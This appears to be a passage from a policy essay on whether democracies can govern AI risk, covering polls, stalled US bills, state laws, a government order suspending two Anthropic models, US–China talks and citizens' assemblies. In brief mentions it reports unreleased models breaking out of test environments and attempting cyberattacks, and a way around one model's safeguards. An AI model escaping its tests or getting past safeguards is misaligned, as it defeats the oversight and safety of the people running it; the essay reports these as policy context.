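For now, some of the most effective warnings come from individuals. The privacy professionals' association IAPP (2026) relays a report that a bipartisan group of US senators began work on a safety bill largely because an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned. He warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. Such warnings depend on someone being willing to give up a job, and senators then have to decide how much to believe one person.

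Experts were quick to assess another problem. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published findings by one of its internal models on lattice cryptography, which is meant to protect data against quantum computers. The findings included a new attack. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break the main American standards, and advised organisations to continue switching to quantum-resistant methods. On 3 December NIST, the US standards agency, said it remained confident in those standards.

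Conditions in this case were almost all favourable. Computers had checked the proofs, so the experts could concentrate on what the proofs meant. Banks, governments and Anthropic all wanted a correct answer, and nobody had to win a vote or compensate anyone. In a society that trusted cryptographers less, the panel might have worked just as fast without reassuring anyone.

### Agreeing on a response

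A country needs rough agreement on what developers should have to do and who should bear the cost. American voters seem to agree on at least the first. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 people in October 2026. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll from the same month with a slightly different question.

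| | Government does too little to regulate AI (USC) | Want more regulation of AI (Navigator) |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 86% | 74% |
| Independents (USC includes others) | 72% | 56% |
| Republicans | 68% | 61% |
| Everyone | 76% | 66% |

In the USC survey, 73% of daily AI users also thought the government was doing too little. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Scripps News, 2026) puts the share who hold that view at 64%. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a survey that found strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and for tests designed by the government.

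Survey respondents can ask for more regulation without giving anything up. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll that asked about a possible drawback. In the poll, 63% of people saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially likely to put a high priority on keeping the lead over countries such as China.

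Some people who refuse to slow AI development alone might accept a slowdown if they were assured that China would slow down too. Others want the United States to be ahead whatever China does, so no promise from Beijing would change their minds.

American and Chinese officials have talked about AI, with modest results. They held their first formal meeting on the subject in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Fortune (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was due to host Xi in September for a summit on AI risk and safety, and had banned imports of new Chinese humanoid robots. Governments can compete over robots and still cooperate on safety, but each would want to inspect the other's AI models before trusting a promise about them.

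Weaker capacity would make both kinds of agreement harder. If views on AI split along party lines, as views on climate change have, a senator who backed a safety rule would risk a primary challenge. So far, both the risk and the reward for backing one are small. A member of Congress can still disappoint most voters on AI without losing many votes, because most people don't rank it among their top issues. In Navigator's polls, the share who put AI in their top five rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, but 61% chose inflation and the cost of living.

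### Getting to a decision

Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new government rules for AI, but Congress has passed very little AI legislation. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes (Legisletter, *AI Regulation*). In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let victims of such fakes sue, but in August the law firm Steptoe (2026) still listed it as having passed only the Senate.

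On 4 June 2026, three Republican and three Democratic House members released the most detailed attempt at a wider law, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. It would also require audits twice a year. In return, it would override state laws on developing AI models for three years, though not state laws on how people use them.

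Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft bill and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned the floor on state legislation into a ceiling. Another safety group liked its attention to catastrophic risk but thought it protected too little to justify overriding the states. By contrast, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress’s court* argues that companies cannot build national products while each state expects something different.

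The draft's problem looks like distributive conflict. Suppose a Democrat values the audits at 3 and the loss of state laws at −4, while a Republican values a single national rule at 3 and the audits at −1. Together they gain 1 from the bill, but the Democrat loses 1 and votes no. If tougher audits were worth 5 to the Democrat and −2 to the Republican, each would gain 1. A deal would then be possible, but both would have a reason to hold out for better terms.

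Opponents also lack some assurance that a three-year freeze on state AI rules will end after three years. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze from a budget bill. Even in three years, the tasks that AI agents can do alone would become about 35 times as long at the current pace.

Another attempt followed in September, with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune negotiating, according to IAPP. Thune led the Senate's majority and Cruz chaired the committee responsible for technology, so the talks already included the holders of two offices that often block bills. Nevertheless, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that it was unclear whether senators would even introduce a bill before the election. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*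 (2026) had earlier cited President Trump's opposition to regulation and a lack of consensus.

CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the September recess until AI safeguards had passed. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only action Congress could plausibly take before the election was a weak measure on AI's electricity costs.

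Democrats won both chambers in November, but any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse and have to start again. A broad package from Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the June draft, and the Democrat Ted Lieu is something of a placeholder until then, according to PYMNTS (2026). Several House committees would each have to consider and vote on their part of it. The election doesn't change the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate, or the two-thirds majorities needed to override a president's veto. Decisions held up by these rules are blocked in the strict sense, and greater trust between the parties would only partly unblock them.

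States have moved faster than Congress. California's governor vetoed one AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a lighter one in September 2025, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois now have laws on frontier AI too. A federal bill must get past every veto player, but developers face new rules as soon as one important state passes them. If each of 50 states independently had a 5% chance of passing a law in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 92%. Federal preemption would close this route, so it matters a great deal whether Congress could then be relied on to act.

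The slowest decision took 13 years of discussion at the United Nations. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's approval. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026), experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The Geneva talks need consensus, so a single government can hold them up. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, voted 166 to 3 for further consultations on these weapons.

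The consensus rule is only part of the explanation. The United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Countries with advanced armies have the most to give up, and each would worry that its rivals were cheating. Most governments could write a treaty without them, as they did for landmines in 1997, but it would not bind the armies most likely to use the weapons.

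### Disagreement and lobbying

Some of what looks like a loss of capacity may be honest disagreement. A member of Congress who thinks that AI poses little danger, or that a rushed law would do more harm than the danger, is doing the job properly by voting no. People who are worried about AI also disagree about what to do. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes three proposals before the Senate in September, none with a timetable for a vote. Kennedy, a Republican, wanted a way to shut AI systems down, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley, also a Republican, had his own safety bill.

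Lobbying is the other obvious explanation. In August 2025, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million that opposes a patchwork of state rules. But the industry is divided. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026, and IAPP reports that OpenAI was lobbying Congress, in public and in private, to act. A company can sincerely want a federal law and still want it to be weak enough to comply with easily, especially if it would override stricter state laws.

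Lobbying and honest disagreement could both explain why bans on fake intimate images have passed while other AI laws have stalled. The bans have few rich or organised opponents, and hardly anyone disputes that the images do harm. Measures that most independent experts support and most developers oppose would be a better test. If those kept failing even after the evidence for them improved, lobbying would be the more likely cause.

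In a society with weaker capacity, honest disagreement would last longer because people would have fewer sources of evidence they all accepted. Organised lobbies would also gain influence, since small groups can pay for their own experts and keep up pressure for years.

### Making promises and rules stick

Rules on AI need someone who can inspect developers and impose penalties that outweigh the gains from cheating. Voluntary promises usually come with neither inspections nor such penalties. In a safety policy first published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the development of more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that the world may end up less safe if careful developers stop while others continue. The race model of 2013 gives this argument some support.

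Anthropic may have been willing to pause if its rivals had to as well, and only lacked assurance that they would. Or it may have intended to keep going even then, free-riding on other people's safety efforts. We can't tell which from its decision, because a company would drop the promise in either case. A better test is how hard a company lobbies for a rule that would bind both it and its rivals.

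The company's argument did not persuade critics. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reports that the organisers cited the February decision and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

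A law could provide the assurance that a promise lacks, if its penalties are large enough. The June draft would fine developers up to $1 million a day. The smallest companies covered by the main duties have $500 million in annual revenue, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine would take nearly three quarters of their revenue. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the same fine would be less than 1% of daily revenue, and the company might treat it as a cost of doing business. Deterring the largest developers would require a penalty that grew with revenue, or a regulator that could stop a model's release.

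Weaker state capacity would leave the response to AI risk with too few inspectors and slow courts. Most Americans already doubt that the usual institutions can regulate AI. When Navigator polled people on which bodies they would most trust to do so, allowing up to three choices, 48% picked independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies, while 17% trusted none of the options.

### Correcting mistakes

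Governments will probably need to change whatever they decide about AI within a few years. The European Union has already had to revise its AI Act, which became law in 2024. Duties for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed duties for AI built into products such as machinery, which were due later, to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

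Officials said that companies could not comply yet because the technical standards were not ready. If so, the problem was a shortage of administrative capacity, which none of the four usual explanations covers. But distributive conflict also played a part. Businesses had pressed for relief, and the delay gives employers another 16 months before they must meet the new duties, while job applicants rejected by faulty software go without the protection those duties would provide.

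The amendment can count as a failure to enforce the law or as a successful correction to it, depending on whether the original dates were realistic. It mostly concerns how organisations use AI, so it is weak evidence about frontier AI. It does show that the EU could still change course quickly, since it was in force about eight months after the European Commission proposed it in November 2025. It also included a ban on apps that create fake nude images, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

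A society that is bad at correcting its mistakes should be more careful about making rules. One safeguard in the June draft is that its preemption ends after three years unless Congress renews it. An expiry date works well when legislators are likely to return to the subject, but if Congress were deadlocked in 2029, the preemption would end whether or not it had worked. The draft's sponsors also asked for comments before introducing a formal bill, though AI-written letters could make such consultation less informative.

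### When the president acts alone

A president can decide much faster than Congress. In early June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the government barred all foreign nationals from using it and a more capable model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the ban also covered the company's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer.

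Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and said the method had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company called the order disproportionate. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but the government had not published the evidence others would need to judge it.

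The restrictions ended on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security problems, report any misuse it detected to officials, and help write standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (Weyl, Evans and White, 2026) takes the episode as a sign that AI is advancing much faster than the institutions that govern it. The episode also showed that a government can get a powerful model switched off within hours, which would be very valuable in a real emergency.

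The order was issued quickly, but with less accountability. Nobody voted on it or could comment on it beforehand, and American law exempts most export-control decisions from the usual court review. Other developers learned little about how to avoid the same treatment. The administration had also argued publicly with Anthropic earlier in the year over military uses of its models. Without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the order reflected a sound security judgement or a grudge, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill may hesitate to criticise it.

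Policy also changes with the president's mood. On 14 September, Trump dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026). In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

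A charitable reading is that he was responding to new information, as correcting a policy requires. But a developer planning a data centre, or a foreign government deciding whether to trust an American promise, needs to know what the policy will be next year.

Executive action therefore fills part of the gap. It works best for responding to emergencies and bringing companies into negotiations, and it can continue even where democratic checks have weakened, much as backsliding countries kept adopting climate policies. It cannot create most new rights to sue, fund a large agency for long without Congress, or override state laws by itself. It is also easy to undo. In 2023 Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

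## Should the capacity be repaired before AI is governed?

Hardly anyone proposes waiting to govern AI until politics works better. People disagree about where governments and donors should put scarce money and attention first. Some want to strengthen institutions while lawmakers write AI rules. Others want quick deals between the few governments and companies that matter most, or small agreements that people can improve as they learn.

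### Strengthening institutions

A safety law needs an agency that can enforce it and courts that can hear appeals. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues therefore want governments to strengthen institutions alongside the technical work on AI safety. Their most detailed proposal copies AI companies' safety policies, in which a new ability triggers new precautions. A court could let AI draft research memos with few safeguards. But if AI began recommending bail, the court would have to tell defendants about its use, keep full records, get a human's approval and offer an appeal. Agencies would also test their consultations against simulated floods of AI-written comments and avoid depending on a single AI supplier.

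Some people expect society to adapt to AI without such plans, as it did to the printing press. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that society may have years to adapt this time, rather than decades, and that AI may weaken the organisations that would have to adapt.

Weyl and colleagues call this work "reverse alignment" because it prepares society for AI rather than AI for society. They would rebuild Congress's ability to analyse technology, which it lost when it defunded its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Their precedents include the American reforms of the Progressive Era, which created independent regulators and a professional civil service, and the Bretton Woods conference, where 44 nations agreed on new economic institutions. But the reforms came after decades of corporate abuse, and the conference came after a depression and during a world war, so these precedents are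 better evidence that societies can rebuild institutions than that societies will do so before a disaster.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, which they call the most neglected defence. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so a deal among a few developers would not keep dangerous abilities away from everyone else. A hospital with tested backups, for instance, can recover from a cyberattack whichever model the attacker used, and it can set up those backups without anyone agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

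### A deal among the few

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that waiting is dangerous. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks AI much smarter than humans would probably wipe out humanity if developers built it with anything like current methods. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ calculations and monitors those above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 leading chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The treaty would also restrict research, since developers could otherwise use better algorithms to get around the limit.

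Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the delay might last a couple of years. The longer governments wait, the further chips and knowledge are likely to spread. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. A narrow deal therefore still needs the capacity to coordinate, but mostly in two governments rather than in whole societies.

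*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, recommends a path on which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The path also makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

However, a pause becomes harder to keep the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that computing power keeps growing even while both sides comply, so each year a secret project would need less time to reach the level at which AI development was paused. Suppose such a project would need 20 years with the chips a country could hide in 2035. If the number of chips it could hide doubled every year, those hidden in 2040 could do the same work in seven and a half months.

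China also has little reason to accept a freeze while it is behind. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. They also note that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all called for slower development, after unreleased models broke out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) suggests starting with a shared definition of urgent safety concerns and some joint access to research.

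In September 2026 the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Two months later in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. This agreement would not by itself slow the training of new models.

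### Starting small

Charles Sabel and David Victor think that negotiators often start at the wrong end. In Boston Review's *Can the world meet the challenge of climate change?*, they argue that a binding global deal should be the outcome of cooperation, not its starting point. Their method has five steps:

1. A few willing participants agree on a rough goal.
2. Companies and local officials try different ways of reaching it.
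3. People with experience of similar problems review the results.
4. The participants tighten or relax the goal.
5. Anyone who persistently refuses to improve risks losing access to important markets.

The Montreal Protocol worked this way for asthma inhalers, which used ozone-depleting gases to push medicine into the lungs. A committee consulted doctors, drug companies and manufacturers about substitutes, country by country. Once companies had invented good substitutes, the committee gave notice that the old inhalers would be banned. When a problem proved harder than expected, the parties granted exemptions or extended deadlines. Sabel and Victor, in *Fixing the Climate*, find similar learning behind electric cars and Europe's progress against water pollution.

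The political theorist Alyssa Battistoni replies that this neglects power. *We Need Political Not Technological Innovation* puts the value of CFC production at $2.2 billion in 1987, and oil and gas revenue at $2.5 trillion in 2019. Battistoni also thinks lasting policies need popular support, which regulators and companies cannot create by bargaining in private.

The same objection applies to AI, whose leading developers are rich and politically active. But exchanging incident reports would be a good first step of the kind Sabel and Victor describe. If American officials can confirm a Chinese warning, they have more reason to trust the next one, much as Ostrom's irrigators learned from watching one another that most people obeyed the rules.

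*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends regular review and revision as the default for new technologies, including AI. For extreme risks, it says regulators should identify the dangers in advance and use scenarios to plan for them. A committee can extend an inhaler deadline but cannot reverse a permanent catastrophe, so learning from mistakes suits medical chatbots much better than systems that might escape human control.

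Such learning is still unproven, even for ordinary products. The EU's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test AI for a limited time under supervision. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) says it is still contested whether sandboxes can deliver both innovation and safety.

### Tools for finding agreement

All three approaches need people who disagree to find something they can accept. In Taiwan, volunteers built a consultation platform called vTaiwan after protesters occupied the legislature in 2014 over a trade deal with China. It used Pol.is, software that lets people post short statements and vote on other people's, but not reply to them. The software groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports. With two groups, a simplified version of its score is

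score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose group A has 700 people and group B has 300. One statement has the support of 90% of A and 10% of B, giving it 660 supporters and a score of 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1). Another has the support of 65% of each group, giving it 650 supporters and a score of 0.42 (0.65 × 0.65). A majority vote would favour the first statement, but Pol.is ranks the second far higher.

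Community Notes, which adds readers' corrections to posts on X, uses a similar idea. The software estimates

predicted rating = baseline + reader's generosity + note's quality + (reader's leaning × note's leaning)

and normally publishes a note only if the quality term reaches about 0.4. Suppose the baseline is 0.2, readers are equally generous, and left- and right-leaning readers score −1 and +1. A note that everyone on the left rates 1 and everyone on the right rates 0 gets a quality of 0.3 and a leaning of −0.5. It stays unpublished even if 90 of its 100 raters are on the left, although its average rating is then 0.9. A note that both sides rate 0.8 gets a quality of 0.6 and appears.

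Weyl and colleagues, who favour such designs, report that people across the political spectrum trust the notes and that a note roughly halves further resharing of a post. However, many posts have mostly finished spreading before a note appears. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues (2024) found no clear fall in overall engagement with misleading posts after the system was introduced. In 2025 the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported that more than 90% of submitted notes never appeared. Requiring agreement between opposing camps keeps out partisan notes but leaves many false claims uncorrected.

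AI can help write statements that a group accepts. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator in experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a political question, and the AI drafted statements for the whole group. The members ranked the drafts and criticised the winner, and the AI revised it. People preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time. Views within the groups also moved closer together. But the human mediators were other participants, not professionals, and nobody had to pay for anything the group endorsed.

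A larger trial followed in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in early 2025. Nearly 8,000 residents cast over a million votes on about 4,000 ideas for the area's future, and Google's software summarised the results. More than half of the ideas won at least 80% support. The participants were volunteers, however, and proposals such as adding restaurants are easier to agree on than questions such as whose taxes should rise.

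### Getting a government to act

Finding agreement is often easier than getting a government to act on it. In 2015, participants on the vTaiwan platform largely agreed that Uber's drivers should have insurance and proper licences, and officials promised rules along those lines. Uber still suspended its service for two months in 2017 in a dispute over fines. By 2018, vTaiwan's organisers said officials had acted on more than 80% of the 26 issues discussed there. But the government had no duty to follow the results, and use of the platform later declined.

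Taiwan got a quicker result in 2024, when fake advertisements impersonating public figures were spreading online. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that 447 randomly selected citizens met in an online assembly of 44 rooms, and that AI combined their proposals the same day. The citizens wanted platforms to be liable for unsolicited deepfakes and to label unsigned ads. The legislature passed a law about four months later, with support from several parties, and impersonation ads fell by 94% within a year. The new penalties may have contributed more to the fall than the assembly did. Audrey Tang, a co-author of the paper, was Taiwan's digital minister when the assembly met.

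Ireland has had the best-known results. A judge chaired its Citizens' Assembly of 2016–18, whose 99 members were chosen to resemble the population. After five weekends on abortion, 87% voted against keeping the constitutional ban unchanged, and 64% supported access without restriction as to reasons. A parliamentary committee examined the assembly's proposals, and in May 2018 voters repealed the ban by 66% to 34%. The assembly probably helped cautious politicians to act, but public opinion had been changing for years.

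The same assembly made 13 recommendations on climate change, which influenced a 2021 law that requires the country to halve its emissions by 2030. The government did not adopt the assembly's proposed tax on emissions from farming, an industry with a strong lobby. Agreement among a hundred people who have studied a question also does not guarantee that millions of voters who haven't studied it will agree. A later assembly recommended changing the constitution's wording on family and care. The government put its own versions of the changes to voters in March 2024, and they rejected both by wide margins.

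France's experience shows the harm in promising too much. President Emmanuel Macron told 150 citizens that he would put their climate proposals to parliament, put them to voters or enact them as regulations, all "without filter". He then rejected some, and officials weakened others. In 2021 the citizens rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want standing citizens' assemblies on AI, and a rule requiring regulators to adopt the assemblies' recommendations or publicly explain why not. Companies can ignore public advice too. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for an AI model, and trained a research version on the result. It later used one of these principles, on disability rights, in a commercial model. A similar rule for companies would have required Anthropic to explain why it left out the rest.

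### When capacity serves bad ends

A society that acts together well can do great harm, as China did when it forced farmers into communes. A government that persuades its AI companies to merge might stop them from racing one another, but then race a foreign rival even faster. Inspectors who track chips and question researchers could also help a government harass scientists it dislikes. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty creates some authoritarian risk, but think the present course creates more.

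AI makes this problem worse because it reduces the work needed to investigate people. Suppose a regulator has enough staff to investigate 100 companies a year, so it picks the worst offenders. If AI lets it investigate 10,000, it can add every company whose owner has criticised the minister.

Powers meant for an emergency can also outlast it. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France declared a state of emergency, and within weeks police used it to put 24 climate activists under house arrest before the UN summit. Parliament extended the emergency six times. When it ended two years later, a new law made several of the powers permanent. In the United States, an emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2025, because presidents can renew emergencies every year. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto its decision.

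The American law professor Bruce Ackerman (2004) proposed reversing that default, so that emergency powers would expire unless legislators renewed them by majorities of 60%, then 70%, then 80%. A party with 55% of the seats could start an emergency but could not prolong it without its opponents' votes. But a minority could also end powers that the country still needed.

Weyl and colleagues propose permanent records of government decisions that involve AI, so that legislatures and the public can check them. They also propose public legal models to help citizens challenge officials, and a way for people to prove that they are real, unique humans without revealing who they are. This anonymity matters because a database built to deliver welfare, such as India's biometric identity system, can also be used for surveillance if the government becomes less democratic.

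Records are useful only if somebody independent can act on them. A party that controls the legislature and the courts can read the records of its own actions and do nothing. A democracy can correct its mistakes promptly and still mistreat a minority, because the majority may not see that as a mistake. Strengthening the capacity therefore requires enforceable rights as well as elections and reviews.

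### Two years or twenty

How long governments have makes a big difference to what they should do first. If advanced AI has the same chance p of arriving each year, the chance that a reform taking n years is ready first is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 20%, a two-year reform has a 64% chance of being ready and a ten-year reform only 11%. If p is 3%, those chances rise to 94% and 74%.

| | About two years | Twenty years or more |
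|---|---|---|
| Strengthen institutions | Too slow for major reform, but incident reporting and emergency plans could help | Strong, because new agencies and courts have time to mature |
| Narrow deal | The best chance of slowing the leading developers, if leaders want one | Useful for buying time, but growing computing power makes it harder to keep |
| Start small and revise | Time for perhaps one or two rounds of learning | Strong for ordinary harms, but not for irreversible ones |

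Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* argues for urgency. Amodei wants to begin with transparency laws, then use the evidence they produce to write stricter ones. But he also thought powerful AI might be one or two years away, which would leave little time for the second step. An emergency agreement between leading developers and their governments would make more sense on that timeline, even if it were crude and temporary.

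The slow adoption of AI in risky settings supports the longer timeline. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a hospital tool for detecting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. If such failures keep delaying adoption, regulators will have time to learn. However, slow adoption in hospitals offers little protection from a model that its developer uses internally or that a criminal steals.

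Some measures make sense on both timelines. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), written with forecasters who expect much faster change than Kapoor does, supports transparency from developers, independent audits and government tracking of AI progress. It opposes letting AI control critical systems on its own or improve itself without monitoring. A government could begin hiring auditors now, without first settling when advanced AI will arrive or winning back the public's trust.
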